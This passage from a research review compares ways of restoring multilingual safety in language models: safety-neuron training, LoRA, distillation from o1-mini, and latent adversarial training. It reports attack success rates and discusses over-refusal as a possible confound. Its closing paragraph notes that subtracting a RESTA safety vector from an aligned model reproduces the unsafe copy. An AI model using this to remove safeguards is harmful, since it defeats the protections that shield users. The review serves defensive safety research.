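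| Bengali | 65.7% | 6.0% | 11.4% |

The Bengali figures do not settle which method is better, because the later paper lists the earlier method's rate as 10.0% instead of 6.0%.

Some of the benefit extended to languages the researchers had left out. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1 without any Bengali data, its Bengali rate still fell from 66–73% to 13–15% on two tests. Xie and colleagues tested five languages, including Javanese and Vietnamese, that they had not used to find the neurons. The average rate across these languages fell from 18.7% to 4.8% in Llama-3.1 and from 14.4% to 9.0% in Qwen3-8B.

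English data alone did not reliably replace translations. Training the same neurons on English examples cut Llama-3.1's average rate from 31.5% to 11.0%, but raised Qwen3's from 19.9% to 21.7% and Gemma-2-9B's from 10.9% to 23.5%. This matches the layer-swapping experiment, where the English safety expert was much safer than the original model for Llama-3.1 but barely different for Qwen3.

Is it necessary to find the right neurons at all? The two papers disagree. In the first, ordinary LoRA on the same kind of data hardly changed Qwen3's rate, but that paper also prints identical LoRA results for Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, so at least one of them is probably a mistake. In the second, ordinary LoRA produced the safest models, at a cost in mathematics:

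| Method | Qwen3: unsafe | Qwen3: mathematics | Llama-3.1: unsafe | Llama-3.1: mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16.4% | 56.0% | 26.5% | 47.0% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 5.5% | 44.4% | 4.7% | 38.1% |
| English safety neurons | 8.3% | 45.0% | 6.8% | 43.9% |
| Shared safety neurons | 7.5% | 58.0% | 5.3% | 46.1% |

On this evidence, the advantage of training only the shared neurons is that the model keeps its other abilities. However, the mathematics scores would not show whether the model had begun to refuse harmless questions about medicines or computer security, because mathematics questions do not look dangerous. Such over-refusal could partly explain a very low attack success rate.

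### When training on safe answers backfires

A different team, Zhang and colleagues in their study of knowledge distillation, got the opposite result from a similar recipe. Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a stronger one. Training on o1-mini's replies to harmful prompts had raised the unsafe-answer rate of all three smaller models on MultiJail, though the rise in Llama-3-8B could be chance. The team then repeated the training with only the plain refusals:

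| Model | Original | Trained on all replies | Trained on plain refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |

The researchers attribute part of the damage to borderline replies, which are safe but close to harmful material. Some discussed controversial history, some safely continued an unsafe role-play, and others answered multiple-choice questions about which of several responses was safe. Another model classified 57.2% of o1-mini's replies as simple refusals. A stronger model may be able to stop a careful discussion at the right point, but a small model that copies its wording may learn only to engage with the subject.

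Removing the borderline replies made Qwen3 and Llama-3 safer than they were originally, which supports this account. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because Gemma-2's rate was still more than twice its starting level. The filtered dataset was also smaller, which may account for some of the improvement. Zhang and colleagues suggest two further causes: the small models may have amplified o1-mini's occasional unsafe answers, and the training may have made them lose earlier skills. Llama-3's score in mathematics fell from 70.4% to 62.6%, and filtering did not restore it.

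Better language ability explains some of the rise in unsafe answers from Qwen3. Before training, most of its Swahili answers made no sense. After training, that share fell by about 10 points, and unsafe answers rose by a similar amount. Unsafe answers also rose in three larger models, of 12 to 14 billion parameters, by 0.9 to 8.4 points.

On the same benchmark, ordinary LoRA training on safe answers made Qwen3-8B much safer in Xie and colleagues' experiments but less safe here. The teams used different training data and settings, and their starting rates for the model differ, so the cause is uncertain. Developers should at least read a sample of the answers they plan to train on, because a reply that is safe to show a user can still be a poor training example.

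### Training a model to refuse under pressure

Ordinary refusal training uses harmful requests as people might write them. Dunca, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *MULBERE*, used latent adversarial training, which makes refusing harder during practice. At each step, the software searches for a small disturbance δ to the model's internal activations h that makes a harmful answer likely. It then trains the weights θ to refuse despite the disturbance:

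minimise over θ: −log p(refusal | prompt, h + δ; θ)

The full method also penalises harmful answers directly. The team trained Llama-2-7B-Chat in English, Spanish, Korean, Arabic, Swahili and Amharic, one after another. After each language, they fine-tuned the model on harmless conversations to keep it useful as an assistant.

The version with English conversations gave the best results. Its attack success rate fell from 4.7% to 2.6% in English and from 5.5% to 1.1% in Korean. It also fell in three languages that the adversarial training did not include: from 5.5% to 2.0% in Chinese, from 5.9% to 0.1% in Greek and from 5.8% to 0.4% in Vietnamese. Adversarial training in English alone raised the English rate to 7.0%. Exam scores stayed about the same or improved slightly.

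The original model was already fairly safe on this test, and the team used 100 prompts per language, so many of these gains amount to three to six prompts. The judge was validated only in English and was inaccurate in Swahili and Amharic. The experiment is therefore much weaker evidence of a large improvement in safety than the neuron studies, whose models started with far higher rates of unsafe responses in Korean and Bengali.

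### Would a repair survive more fine-tuning?

MULBERE comes closest to testing whether a repaired model stays safe under further fine-tuning. Its training recipe follows every round of adversarial training with fine-tuning on harmless conversations, and the model was still safer at the end. But Dunca and colleagues did not then fine-tune the finished model for a new purpose or attack it with harmful examples. The studies of RESTA, learned masks, layer swapping, sparse editing, neuron training and distillation did not test their repaired models this way either.

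A repair probably won't last by itself, because nothing in the next round of ordinary fine-tuning protects the restored refusals. Concentrating the repair in a few neurons may not help either. When Poppi and colleagues froze the safety-related weights that languages share, fine-tuning still made the model unsafe by changing other weights.

Developers can repeat some repairs with little computation. Bhardwaj and colleagues used the same safety vectors for all five of their fine-tuning tasks, so a team could store a vector and add it to the model after each update. The team would still have to retest the model, because a vector computed from the original weights may work less well after several rounds of training. Sparse editing would need new activations from the updated model, but only one more calculation.

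Repeating the repair does not protect against an attacker who has the weights. Subtracting the full RESTA vector from the aligned model reproduces exactly the unsafe copy used to make the vector.
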